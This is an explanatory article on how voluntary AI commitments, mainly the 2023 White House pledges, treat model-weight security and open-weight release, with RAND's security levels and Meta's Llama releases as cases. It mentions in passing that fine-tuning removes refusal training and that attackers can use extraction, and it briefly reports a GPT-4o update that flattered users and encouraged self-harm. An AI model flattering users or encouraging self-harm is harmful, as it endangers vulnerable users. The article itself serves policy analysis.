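# Model Weight Security Pledges and Open-Weight Release in Voluntary AI Commitments

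## Model weights: guarding them and publishing them

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and that determine what it does. Anyone who has the files containing the weights can run and alter the model. From 2023, governments obtained promises from AI companies to protect weights from theft, leaks and unauthorised access. Some of these companies, including Meta, published weights for anyone to download both before and after signing. Whether publishing weights was compatible with the promise depends partly on the promise's wording and partly on what happens to weights once they leave a developer's servers.

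### What weights are

A language model produces text through an enormous number of multiplications and additions, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start close to random, and training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's output, so the final weights hold what the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a policy paper from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, treats access to the weights as the key to repurposing a model, and therefore as a central concern of governance.

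Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The resulting weights are a data file, and copying it costs little more than the storage and network time. RAND estimated that running the copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A thief would also need the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its calculations, but might be able to infer that from the structure of the weights.

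This gap between the cost of making weights and the cost of using them is one reason RAND singled them out for protection. The other is that weights are easier to guard than a model's architecture or training data. An engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it, and training data often comes from public sources that anyone can scrape. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so an unauthorised transfer is easier to notice, and most staff can work with a model through software that doesn't give them access to the weights file.

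A closed model is offered only through the servers of its developer or a partner, so users never hold the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer deliberately publishes the weights for download, under any licence and with or without the code and training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives examples of several degrees of access between full secrecy and full openness. Midjourney v7 is available only through an application, while Anthropic's Claude 4 also accepts requests from other companies' software. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune GPT-5 (train it further for their own purposes), but on OpenAI's machines. These three models all count as closed, while Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight.

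Many people call open-weight models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with the code and a permissive licence. Meta publishes the code for running Llama but not the code for training it, and Llama's licence restricts what users may do.

Developers and researchers have good reasons to want open weights. A university or small company can build on a model it could not afford to train, for instance by adapting it to a minority language, and a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient data to a third party. Outside researchers can also examine the model itself, not just its answers. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point to independent safety research that was possible because DeepSeek R1 was published.

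### Access through a server, publication and theft

A developer that offers a model through a server still decides who may use it and for what. It can check customers' identities, watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. It can also reverse an update. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which then ran ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. These controls do not prevent all abuse. Users can still get harmful answers from closed models through prompting, and some researchers have undone safeguards through the fine-tuning services that developers sell. RAND's list of attacks also includes extraction and distillation, in which an outsider uses a model's answers to reconstruct it or to train an imitation.

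The developer also decides whether to publish a model's weights, but it cannot reverse that decision. When OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it gave up the ability to roll the model back, as it had done with GPT-4o a few months earlier. Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at more than 3 million a month from a single site. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but people can still use copies already stored or posted elsewhere. A developer that finds a flaw also cannot make anyone install the corrected version.

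Few of the usual safeguards remain effective once a model's weights are published. Users who run the model on their own hardware can leave out external filters. The model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can remove this behaviour with further training, and well-meaning users sometimes weaken it by accident while adapting the model to a harmless task. A licence remains legally binding but is hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence forbade it.

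Protections last longer when a developer builds them in before release, especially by keeping dangerous material out of the training data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research in which this worked ten times better against malicious retraining than defences added afterwards. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering works when developers remove whole scientific domains, but does little against general tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to apply filtering to gpt-oss failed. A developer can also retrain its own model for harmful purposes before publishing it, to test how dangerous it could become. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability.

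When weights are stolen or leaked, someone other than the developer decides who gets them, and the developer may not find out. The weights are as hard to recall as published ones, and they come without the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. Theft is in some ways worse than publication. The developer of a closed model may have relied on those server-side protections and never prepared the model to be used without them, and the most capable models are mostly closed. A thief also has no reputation or business to lose. However, a thief may well keep the weights private, whereas publication makes them available to everyone at once.

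It is hard to know how often model weights are stolen. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented case up to December 2025. RAND had already counted one irreversible leak of a leading model, and possibly a second, and its references include the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA. The two findings are compatible if theft excludes leaks by people who had permission to hold the weights. Neither finding is very reassuring, since national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of attacks by well-resourced states never become public.

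### What it takes to secure weights

Companies and governments now discuss weight security largely in terms taken from RAND's 2024 report. RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and sorted attackers into five categories by the resources behind a single operation. They matched each category to a security level (SL), which is the protection a system needs to withstand that kind of attacker.

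| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some measures added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; guarded data centres |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with few resources but real access | Restricted interfaces to the weights; insider-threat programme |
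| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone who enters |

Much of weight security consists of limiting access. From SL3 upwards, staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless that number is in the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better interfaces ease the dispute, because researchers pose less risk if they can run experiments on a model without being able to read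 out the weights.

Insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or tampers with the weights. SL2 offers no defence against it, although RAND called insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. An insider-threat programme screens and monitors staff and provides ways to report suspicions, and at SL4 the company occasionally tests its employees' integrity. The same measures help against outsiders who have obtained an employee's password.

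The secure environment is the building, network and machines where the weights are stored and used. RAND's experts were particularly hopeful about confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the rest of the machine even during use, though in mid-2024 they judged it not yet ready for production. An organisation cannot make up for a gap in one area by spending more in another. Strong encryption of one file does not protect the weights if a less secure copy exists elsewhere or the administrator takes a bribe.

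RAND offered the levels as a guide for security teams and said explicitly that they were not a standard. The levels rest on the judgement of experts, who agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some interviewees thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a determined great power. In 2024, RAND believed that no company could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

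RAND has since extended the scheme. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, applied it to the techniques and know-how behind AI models, which are harder to protect because they can leak in a conversation. They renamed the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, for weights, to distinguish them from the new ones. In August RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presented a design for SL5 facilities that developers could build with proven technology. The design covers only running finished models, with fixed software and limited outside connections, and RAND recommends it for uses such as national security and emergency response. Training and research at SL5 will take longer. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a cross-industry task force outside RAND, aim to make them possible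 by 2028 or 2029.

Practice falls well short of the upper levels. Some developers have publicly committed to withstanding crime syndicates and insiders, which corresponds to SL3, and others have made no public security commitment.

### Security pledges and release conditions

All these measures protect weights that a developer wants to keep private. RAND excluded models with published weights from its scheme because it saw no value in securing particular copies of something anyone can download. It added that the decision to publish, which its security levels do not settle, should depend on whether a model's risks justify controlling access to it.

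A security pledge is a promise to protect a developer's control over model weights by preventing theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A release condition limits what the developer may do with that control by setting out when it may or may not publish the weights. If a company keeps a new model on an isolated network, vets its staff and gives only a dozen people access to the file, its board can still vote to publish the weights without breaking the security pledge. Another company might promise never to publish a dangerous model but store it on a badly defended server. It would satisfy a strict release condition but could still lose the weights to theft or a leak.

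Security pledges and release conditions also place different demands on companies. A company that has spent $100 million on a model's weights already has reasons to prevent their theft, so a security pledge mostly requires more of what it would do anyway. A release condition can rule out a business strategy. It also requires agreement on how much danger publication adds to what other models already allow, and that is disputed. Özcan and colleagues found in mid-2025 that there was no common standard, so one company could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. There was still no agreement on thresholds in late 2026. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that nobody had yet set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models, and argues that these models need a different margin of safety because publication removes most controls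 on their use.

Three voluntary texts from 2023 and 2024 contain the main promises on weights. On 21 July 2023, as Fortune (2023) reported, seven American companies agreed to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), promising to invest in safeguards for "proprietary and unreleased model weights". On 30 October 2023, the Group of Seven (G7) governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, in which they called on developers of advanced AI to maintain security controls throughout a system's life and named model weights among the things to secure. Sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published on 21 May 2024. They repeated the White House phrase about unreleased weights and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, promised not to develop or deploy a model if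 they could not keep its risks below set thresholds.

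## The 2023 White House commitments: what the weight-security pledge covers

The White House published two texts on 21 July 2023, when it announced its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains the eight commitments in full, and a fact sheet summarises them. Commitment 3 covers model weights in a heading and three sentences. The fact sheet has two sentences on weights, and the one about when companies should release them has no equivalent in the commitments document.

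In September 2023 eight more companies joined: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. They agreed to a revised document, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in which commitment 3 is the same word for word but the scope clause, the sentence that determines which models the promises cover, is different. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

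### Commitment 3, phrase by phrase

In commitment 3, companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...". This commits them to making an effort, but the text doesn't specify how much they must spend or what result they must achieve. A company that spends heavily on security and still has its weights stolen has therefore not necessarily broken the commitment.

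"Proprietary and unreleased" could describe weights that are both, or two separate groups of weights. The difference matters for a model like Llama 2, which Meta had published that same week under its own licence. On the second reading, Meta would arguably have promised to guard a file that anyone could download. The first sentence under the heading avoids this result because it covers only "unreleased AI model weights for models in scope". The limits of the promise therefore depend on the scope clause and on the word "unreleased", which neither the July nor the September document defines.

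Companies commit to treating these weights as "core intellectual property for their business", especially in relation to cybersecurity and insider threats. This commitment covers how carefully a company guards the weights. The company can still keep them secret, license them, sell them or give them away, as the owner of any intellectual property can.

In the next sentence, companies commit to give access only to people "whose job function requires it" and to set up a "robust" programme to detect insider threats. The text sets no maximum number of people, and since each company defines its own jobs, it also decides how many of its staff qualify. The experts RAND later interviewed disagreed sharply on that number. The text also has no separate rule for outside partners, such as cloud providers or research groups, that may need the weights for their work.

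The insider-threat programme must be "consistent with protections provided for their most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". This ties the standard to each company's own practice. A firm with strong security must guard its weights as carefully as its best-kept secrets, but a start-up that has never protected much of anything could comply with far less. Even strong protection for trade secrets can fail against a state. *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House*, the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's reprint of the New York Times report on the announcement, noted that Microsoft was then dealing with a hack organised by the Chinese government. The attackers had somehow obtained a key used to authenticate emails, one of the company's most closely guarded pieces of code.

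The last sentence of commitment 3 requires companies to store and use model weights in an "appropriately secure environment" to lower the risk of "unsanctioned release". The word "appropriately" leaves the level of protection open. The White House did not choose a security standard or promise to develop one. It could not have referred to RAND's security levels, which did not yet exist in 2023.

The phrase "unsanctioned release" bears most directly on open-weight models. It implies that somebody can sanction a release, and since the text gives no regulator or outside body that role, the decision belongs to the company. Theft, a leak by an employee and an accidental upload are all unsanctioned, but commitment 3 does not prevent a release that the company has approved.

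Meta shared the original LLaMA model with research partners, one of whom allegedly leaked the full weights. In *There may be less to Meta's White House A.I. pledge...*, Kahn (2023), the AI editor of Fortune, wrote that a repeat of the leak would clearly violate the pledge. A repeat would certainly be an unsanctioned release, but the companies promised to reduce the risk of such releases, not to guarantee that none would happen. To show a violation, a critic would need evidence that Meta had given access too freely or stored the weights carelessly, and the pledge would have to cover the leaked model.

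Reporters complained at the time about the lack of detail. The Times report found "no specificity" about what strict cybersecurity meant, and added that companies already had an interest in protecting their intellectual property. Wang and colleagues, who later scored the signatories on all eight commitments, found that the document gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. They turned commitment 3 into three yes-or-no tests, covering cybersecurity practices, insider-threat detection and limits on access. None of the tests covers whether a company publishes its weights.

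Microsoft (2023) went further than the White House commitments in its own list of commitments, dated 19 July. It undertook to encrypt model weights in storage and in transit "where applicable", to monitor its systems for data theft by insiders and outsiders, and to apply stricter controls to highly capable models. These promises are more concrete than commitment 3, and broader, since Microsoft did not confine them to unreleased weights or future models. Microsoft also supported a future law to create a licensing regime for the secure development and deployment of highly capable models. Such a regime could have given a government some say over open-weight release, but Microsoft did not promise to limit its own releases in the meantime.

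### The sentence on release in the fact sheet

The July fact sheet, archived by AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), begins its passage on weights by repeating the heading of commitment 3 almost word for word. It then reports that the companies consider it vital that weights "be released only when intended and when security risks are considered". The commitments document contains no such sentence. The White House repeated the sentence in its September fact sheet for the eight new signatories, and the document accompanying that fact sheet contains nothing similar either.

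The words "only when intended" add little, since an unintended release is also an unsanctioned one. The words about considering security risks mean that a company should examine the dangers before it publishes weights, which is the closest that any of the four White House texts comes to a release condition for weights. The condition is weak because it sets no level of risk at which the company must keep the weights private, so a company could conclude that publication was dangerous and still go ahead. It also does not specify who should examine the risks or how.

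Critics noticed the sentence within days. CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) contains line-by-line comments on the fact sheet by researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Paul Scharre called the sentence "a gaping hole", because less responsible people can strip a model's safeguards once they have its weights. Tim Fist pointed out that it was the announcement's only reference to open-source AI, and argued that many of the other commitments lose much of their value if companies may publish the weights of frontier models. When Kahn asked Meta how the sentence fitted with its support for open release, a spokesperson defended the practice as a way to share the benefits of AI and find weaknesses, and described the safety testing of Llama 2. Companies need only consider the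 security risks to comply with the sentence, and Kahn expected Meta to argue in future that it had done so.

It is unclear whether the fact sheet is part of what the companies promised, as these commentators treated it. OpenAI reproduced the whole commitments document on its website as its list of commitments but only linked to the fact sheet, so its statement omits the sentence on release. On this reading, the document is the companies' promise, and the fact sheet is the government's description of it.

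If only the document counts, a signatory has made no general promise to consider security risks before it publishes weights. This makes little difference for the most powerful new models, since other commitments in the document require testing before a major release. It makes more difference for weaker models, because the document has a scope clause that excludes them and the fact sheet does not. A company that published the weights of a weaker model without a security review would go against the fact sheet as written, but would break no promise in the document.

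The commitments contain no enforcement mechanism, but *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a possible route to enforcement through the Federal Trade Commission. It notes that the FTC can act against unfair and deceptive practices under its Section 5 authority and has previously treated broken public promises as such practices. Such a case would probably be easier to build on a company's own published words than on a White House summary.

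Critics can still fairly hold the companies to the fact sheet in public debate, even if it would be a poor basis for a legal complaint. The White House stated publicly that the companies agreed with the sentence, and company executives attended the announcement. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that Meta was pleased to make "these voluntary commitments", without distinguishing between the two texts.

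Whichever text counts, the promise has no fixed end date. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Shortly before the Biden administration left office, only some of the sixteen signatories explicitly said they would keep to them, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. President Biden's executive order on AI was later rescinded, but Wang and colleagues note that the commitments were not undone.

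### Which models are in scope

The July document covers only generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for images, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The September document compares each new model with "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment".

The September clause, unlike the July clause, applies to companies that are not at the frontier. Suppose a company's best model is well behind GPT-4, and the company trains a better one that is still behind GPT-4. The September clause covers the new model because it surpasses the company's previous best, but the July clause does not, so a company bound only by the July clause has promised nothing about the security of the new model's weights. Meta signed in July, when its newest model, Llama 2, was weaker than GPT-4.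 It could have gone on improving and publishing its models for some time before the July clause covered one.

Neither clause covers the models that companies already had when they signed. OpenAI's promise under commitment 3 therefore did not extend to the weights of GPT-4, which was among the most valuable closed models in the world in July 2023. OpenAI still had strong commercial reasons to protect those weights. Davis Wright Tremaine described the commitments as applying only to the next generation of models.

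The word "overall" creates another gap. Neither document explains how to measure a model's power, such as by test results or training compute. Fist observed that the July clause seemed to leave out specialised systems that lack GPT-4's breadth. If a model were unusually good at designing toxic molecules but poor at everything else, its developer would have no duty under commitment 3 to secure the weights.

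The meaning of "current" is also uncertain. If it refers to the date of signing, the July clause sets a fixed bar at the level of mid-2023, which every leading model of recent years has passed. If it refers to the date when someone applies the clause, the bar rises with every new release by any company. A developer that always stayed slightly behind its competitors would then never have a model in scope, however dangerous its models became.

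A moving bar would also exclude a company's best new model at launch, because the model would then be part of the industry frontier and could not be more powerful than itself. The September clause refers to models a company has "produced", so a new model might drop out of scope as soon as training ended. The White House is very unlikely to have meant this. The July document also lists specific models, which suggests a fixed point of comparison. The bar is therefore more plausibly set at the date of signing, though the text does not settle the matter.

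### What "unreleased" describes

The phrase "unreleased AI model weights" is ambiguous even for a model that is clearly in scope. It can mean weights that the developer has not released, or the weights of a model that the developer has not released as a product. The two meanings are equivalent for most models, but they differ for a closed model that customers already use. The table assumes that each model is in scope.

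| Model | Does commitment 3 apply if "unreleased" describes the weights? | Does it apply if "unreleased" describes the product? |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Yes | Yes |
| Finished, but held back by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Served online, with the weights kept private | Yes | No |
| Published weights | No | No |

If "unreleased" describes the product, a company's duty to protect a closed model's weights ends on the day the model goes on sale. The weights are just as useful to a thief after that day, and the company may have to run copies on many more machines to serve its customers. These weights are also among the most valuable files AI companies own, so a pledge that left them out would miss much of its purpose.

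Some wording in the document supports the product interpretation. The July scope clause calls GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 "currently released models", although their developers had kept the weights of all three private. The document also uses "public releases" in this broad sense elsewhere. A lawyer could argue from this usage that a model is released once the public can use it, and that its weights are then no longer "unreleased AI model weights".

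The case is stronger for the other interpretation, that commitment 3 covers every in-scope model whose weights are still private, whether or not the model is on sale. The commitment is about weights throughout, and its final sentence is about preventing their "unsanctioned release", which must mean the file getting out. It would be odd if "unreleased", two sentences earlier, referred to the product instead. The fact sheet also refers directly to the release of model weights. And the companies promised to protect the weights like their most valuable trade secrets, and a company keeps protecting a secret formula after it starts selling the drink.

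Under both interpretations, the pledge excludes published weights but still applies to companies that plan to publish. An open-weight developer must protect an in-scope model throughout training and testing, until it publishes the weights itself. This duty is useful because if an employee leaks the weights a month early, the company loses the chance to finish its safety tests, add protections or decide against publication.

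The commitments document does not say whether weights count as unreleased when a company has shared them only with selected outsiders, as Meta did when it gave the original LLaMA to research partners. They should count if the purpose is to prevent unsanctioned release, because a leak from a partner would make them public. But a company that wanted to limit its duty to protect the weights could argue that it had already released them.

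### Duties that still apply to an open release

Commitment 3 stops applying when a company publishes a model's weights, but some of the others still apply. The most important are commitment 1, on red-teaming (trying to make a system behave dangerously in order to find its weaknesses), and commitment 6, on public reporting. Both cover major or significant "public releases" of new in-scope models, with no exception for open-weight models.

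Under commitment 1, companies arrange tests by their own staff and by independent experts. The White House document requires significant attention to several kinds of risk:

- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- the use of tools and the control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- societal harms such as bias and discrimination

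The September version is a little looser. Companies need to give these risks significant attention only where relevant to a model's capabilities and use, and red-teaming must be consistent with privacy law and the company's contracts.

Commitment 6 requires a public report on each significant release. The report should describe the safety evaluations, including tests for dangerous capabilities as far as a company can responsibly disclose them. It should cover the model's important limitations, its effects on societal risks and the results of adversarial testing of its "fitness for deployment". Such a report gives people who download an open-weight model some warning of its risks and limitations.

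Two smaller duties also remain. Under commitment 4, companies reward people who report weaknesses in in-scope systems, or add those systems to their existing reward programmes. Michael Depp, one of the CNAS commentators, thought this worked better for closed models, because the company can fix the fault for every user at once. With an open-weight model, a badly handled report may simply alert attackers to the weakness. Commitment 5 requires watermarks or records of origin for images and audio made by publicly available in-scope systems.

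None of these duties determines whether a company may publish a model's weights. The phrase "fitness for deployment" suggests that a model could be unfit, but no commitment requires the company to hold such a model back. A developer could find in red-teaming that its model gave substantial help with a biological weapon and still publish the weights. It would keep commitments 1 and 6 as long as it described the testing in a report, which could leave out the hazardous details.

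This gap was the main concern of Ee and O'Brien in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a 2023 commentary for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They considered one of the announcement's most notable omissions to be detail on how companies decide whether to open-source or otherwise deploy their models. They quoted "only when intended" as part of the commitment, although the phrase comes from the fact sheet. Their criticism does not depend on that phrase, since the commitments document contains even less about release decisions.

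Ee and O'Brien also asked how red-teaming results would reach the people who make those decisions. The commitments do not require a company to brief its senior managers on the results before they decide. They also do not make clear whether outside experts will test the final model or an earlier version. If a dangerous ability appears only in the final version, missing it is more serious with an open-weight model, because the developer cannot withdraw the model after release.

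Ee and O'Brien attributed the omission to disagreement among the companies. Meta had published some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. Both sides had arguments about safety and accountability, as well as business interests. Ee and O'Brien inferred this explanation from the companies' known positions and gave no account of the negotiations, so it is unproven that anyone proposed a rule on publication and met resistance. Disagreement is still the most likely explanation, because all seven companies had to accept the same text. The Times report described the result as "largely the lowest common denominator", which each company could interpret differently.

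## Meta and other open-weight developers that signed the White House pledge

Meta published the weights of Llama 2 on 18 July 2023 and signed the White House commitments three days later. The weights of its first LLaMA model, which it had meant only for approved researchers, had leaked online that March. A year after signing, Meta published the weights of a far stronger model, Llama 3.1 405B. Nvidia, IBM, Stability AI and Cohere, which also publish weights, joined the commitments in September 2023 under a different scope clause.

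### The LLaMA leak and the senators' letter

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 as a model for researchers who lacked large computing resources. Its largest version had 65 billion weights. Meta wrote in *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) that it was "publicly releasing" the model, but according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, it gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case.

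The approval process controlled the spread of the weights for about a week. On Friday 3 March someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server from which Meta could have them removed. Someone also filed a request on Meta's GitHub page to add the link. A Meta spokesperson acknowledged to CyberScoop that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness.

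On 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) and Josh Hawley (Republican), who led the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (U.S. Senate, 2023). They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and treated Meta's decision to distribute the model's weights as the real fault. They thought Meta should have known the model would spread widely, given how little protection it had built into the release. They also noted that Meta called the episode a leak while its chief AI scientist described open models as key to the company's commercial success.

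The senators also criticised the model itself. When asked to write a note from someone pretending to be a son who needed money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. The comparison was uneven because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while Meta had offered LLaMA as a research model without comparable training. The senators accepted that open models help researchers find vulnerabilities and can keep a few large companies from dominating AI, but they thought that, for now, developers could prevent and respond to abuse more effectively with centralised models.

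In the letter, the senators asked Meta to answer nine questions by 15 June. Several concerned security, including how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what safeguards it had used to stop the model from spreading. The senators also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers instead. In question 6, they asked whether Meta had a policy on when a model should not be available to the public, for instance because of its abilities or its size.

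VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Experts told the site that the letter threatened the open-source AI community at a time when Congress had made AI regulation a priority. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told the same subcommittee that he agreed with calls for a new AI regulator.

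Meta signed commitment 3 six weeks after the senators' letter. The commitment covers access, insiders and secure storage, which includes much of what the senators asked about security, but it does not address question 6. It also would not apply to a similar leak of a model about as capable as LLaMA, because the July scope clause limits the commitments to models more powerful than GPT-4 and its rivals.

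### Llama 2 and the pledge

With Llama 2, Meta no longer tried to limit the weights to researchers. It published them under its own commercial licence, and people who accepted the terms could request a download. When Meta signed the commitments on 21 July, it took on no duty to protect these weights, for three separate reasons:

- Meta had already released the weights, and commitment 3 protects only unreleased ones.
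- Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, so it fell outside the July scope clause.
- Meta had approved the release, and commitment 3 is meant to prevent only "unsanctioned" releases.

Publishing Llama 2 before signing the pledge made little difference to Meta's obligations. If Meta had signed first and published in August, the model would still have been out of scope. Even if Llama 2 had been more powerful than GPT-4, the pledge would have committed Meta only to securing the weights before publication, red-teaming the model and producing a report.

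The White House fact sheet's sentence about considering security risks was published three days after Llama 2 was released, too late to apply to that release. Kahn still pressed Meta on the sentence in Fortune. After hearing about the model's safety testing, Kahn expected Meta to answer later challenges by saying it had considered the risks. Three months later, Meta gave the UK government an account of this kind.

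### Meta's submission to the UK summit

In October 2023, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Meta (2023) sent the UK government a description of its safety policies, much of which concerned Llama 2. Meta wrote that employees, contractors and outside vendors had red-teamed the model, and that specific tests had checked whether it could help people produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It briefly reported that the findings were marginal and that it had mitigated them. Meta did not discuss in the submission how long such mitigations would last once users could retrain the model.

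Meta also cited the DEF CON hacking convention, where more than 2,500 people tested models from several companies. The event took place in August, so it cannot have informed Meta's decision to publish in July. The weapons tests are better evidence that Meta considered the risks beforehand, although the submission doesn't include their dates or the level of danger at which Meta would have kept the weights private.

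In the section on securing weights, Meta first said that it already trained and evaluated models in physically secure computing environments, with security matched to the sensitivity of each project and supported by "a variety of insider threat detection programs". It then used the future tense for commitment 3, saying that it "will limit access" to the unreleased weights of frontier systems "as defined in the White House Commitments" to staff who need it, and "will have in place" a robust programme to detect insider threats. The future tense makes sense if Meta thought that none of its models yet met the definition, and Llama 2, its leading published model, did not meet it.

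Meta largely copied the White House text. It replaced "unsanctioned release" with "unapproved release", which makes it even clearer that the promise protects the company's own right to decide whether to release its weights. It also promised to work with the weights in a secure environment but left out the White House's mention of storing them there. The omission was probably loose paraphrase, since it would make little sense to secure weights only while they are in use.

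In a submission to the UK government, Meta said that "not every model or technology is appropriate for open source licences". This is the closest Meta came in the submission to answering the senators' question 6. It did not explain what would make a model inappropriate, and it did not publish criteria for severe risks until its 2025 safety framework. In the same passage of the submission, Meta pointed to more than a thousand models and frameworks it had released over the previous decade, and argued that a large community of contributors finds and fixes risks more quickly.

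Under the heading on monitoring misuse after release, Meta wrote only "See response above", referring to a section on reporting. For Llama 2, that section listed four channels, all of which rely on people reporting to Meta: a GitHub page for problems with the model, a form for risky output, a channel for security bugs and an email address for breaches of the licence.

Meta said it had joined the White House commitments because they reflected an emerging consensus around things it had been building into its products "for years". By its own account, signing required no change of direction, and Meta gave no sign that the pledge had affected its plans to publish weights.

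### Llama 3.1 405B and the moving frontier

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion weights, on 23 July 2024. It presented the model as a rival to the best closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The July 2023 clause covers models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", so whether commitment 3 ever applied to Llama's weights depends on what "current" means.

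If the frontier is fixed at its July 2023 level, the model was probably in scope. GPT-4o improved on the original GPT-4, so a model that rivalled GPT-4o was probably stronger overall than anything on the White House list. Meta would have had to restrict access to the weights and protect them from theft and insider threats until it published them. It is less clear when this duty would have begun. A half-trained model may be much weaker than GPT-4, and the scope clause does not specify whether to judge a model by its current abilities or by its expected abilities once trained.

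If the frontier moves with the industry, commitment 3 covered Llama 3.1 405B only if the model was more powerful overall than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta claimed only that it competed with them, so it was probably out of scope. In that case, Meta had made no promise under the commitment about the model's weights, even when they were complete but not yet released.

The September clause would give a simpler answer, because it compares a new model with the same company's best one. Llama 3.1 405B was stronger than any earlier Llama model.

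| Version of the scope clause | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 405B before publication |
|---|---|---|
| July clause, frontier fixed at July 2023 | Out of scope | Probably in scope |
| July clause, frontier moves with the industry | Out of scope | Probably out of scope |
| September clause | Out of scope, as Meta's existing best model | In scope |

The September clause probably did not apply to Meta. Wang and colleagues write that the White House "modified the scope" when the second group joined, which could suggest a change for everyone. But the September document lists commitments that companies "are making" and does not mention any change for the first seven. Meta's submission to the UK also suggests that the July clause applied. Although Meta wrote the submission after the September announcement, it cited its July signature and limited its promise to "frontier AI systems", a term that fits the July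 clause better.

Meta could publish the weights of Llama 3.1 405B under all of these interpretations. The choice between them matters more for testing and reporting, because Meta had to arrange red-teaming and publish a report under commitments 1 and 6 only if the model was in scope. Otherwise, Meta could release a model close to the best in the world to everyone without having committed to either. That would be a strange result for commitments aimed at the most powerful models, and it is another reason to prefer a fixed frontier.

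### The open-weight companies that signed in September 2023

The White House announced the second group of signatories on 12 September 2023 in *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Four of the eight published the weights of prominent models while the commitments were in force. Nvidia released Nemotron-4 340B, IBM released the Granite 3.0 family, Cohere released Command R+ for non-commercial use, and Stability AI released the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5.

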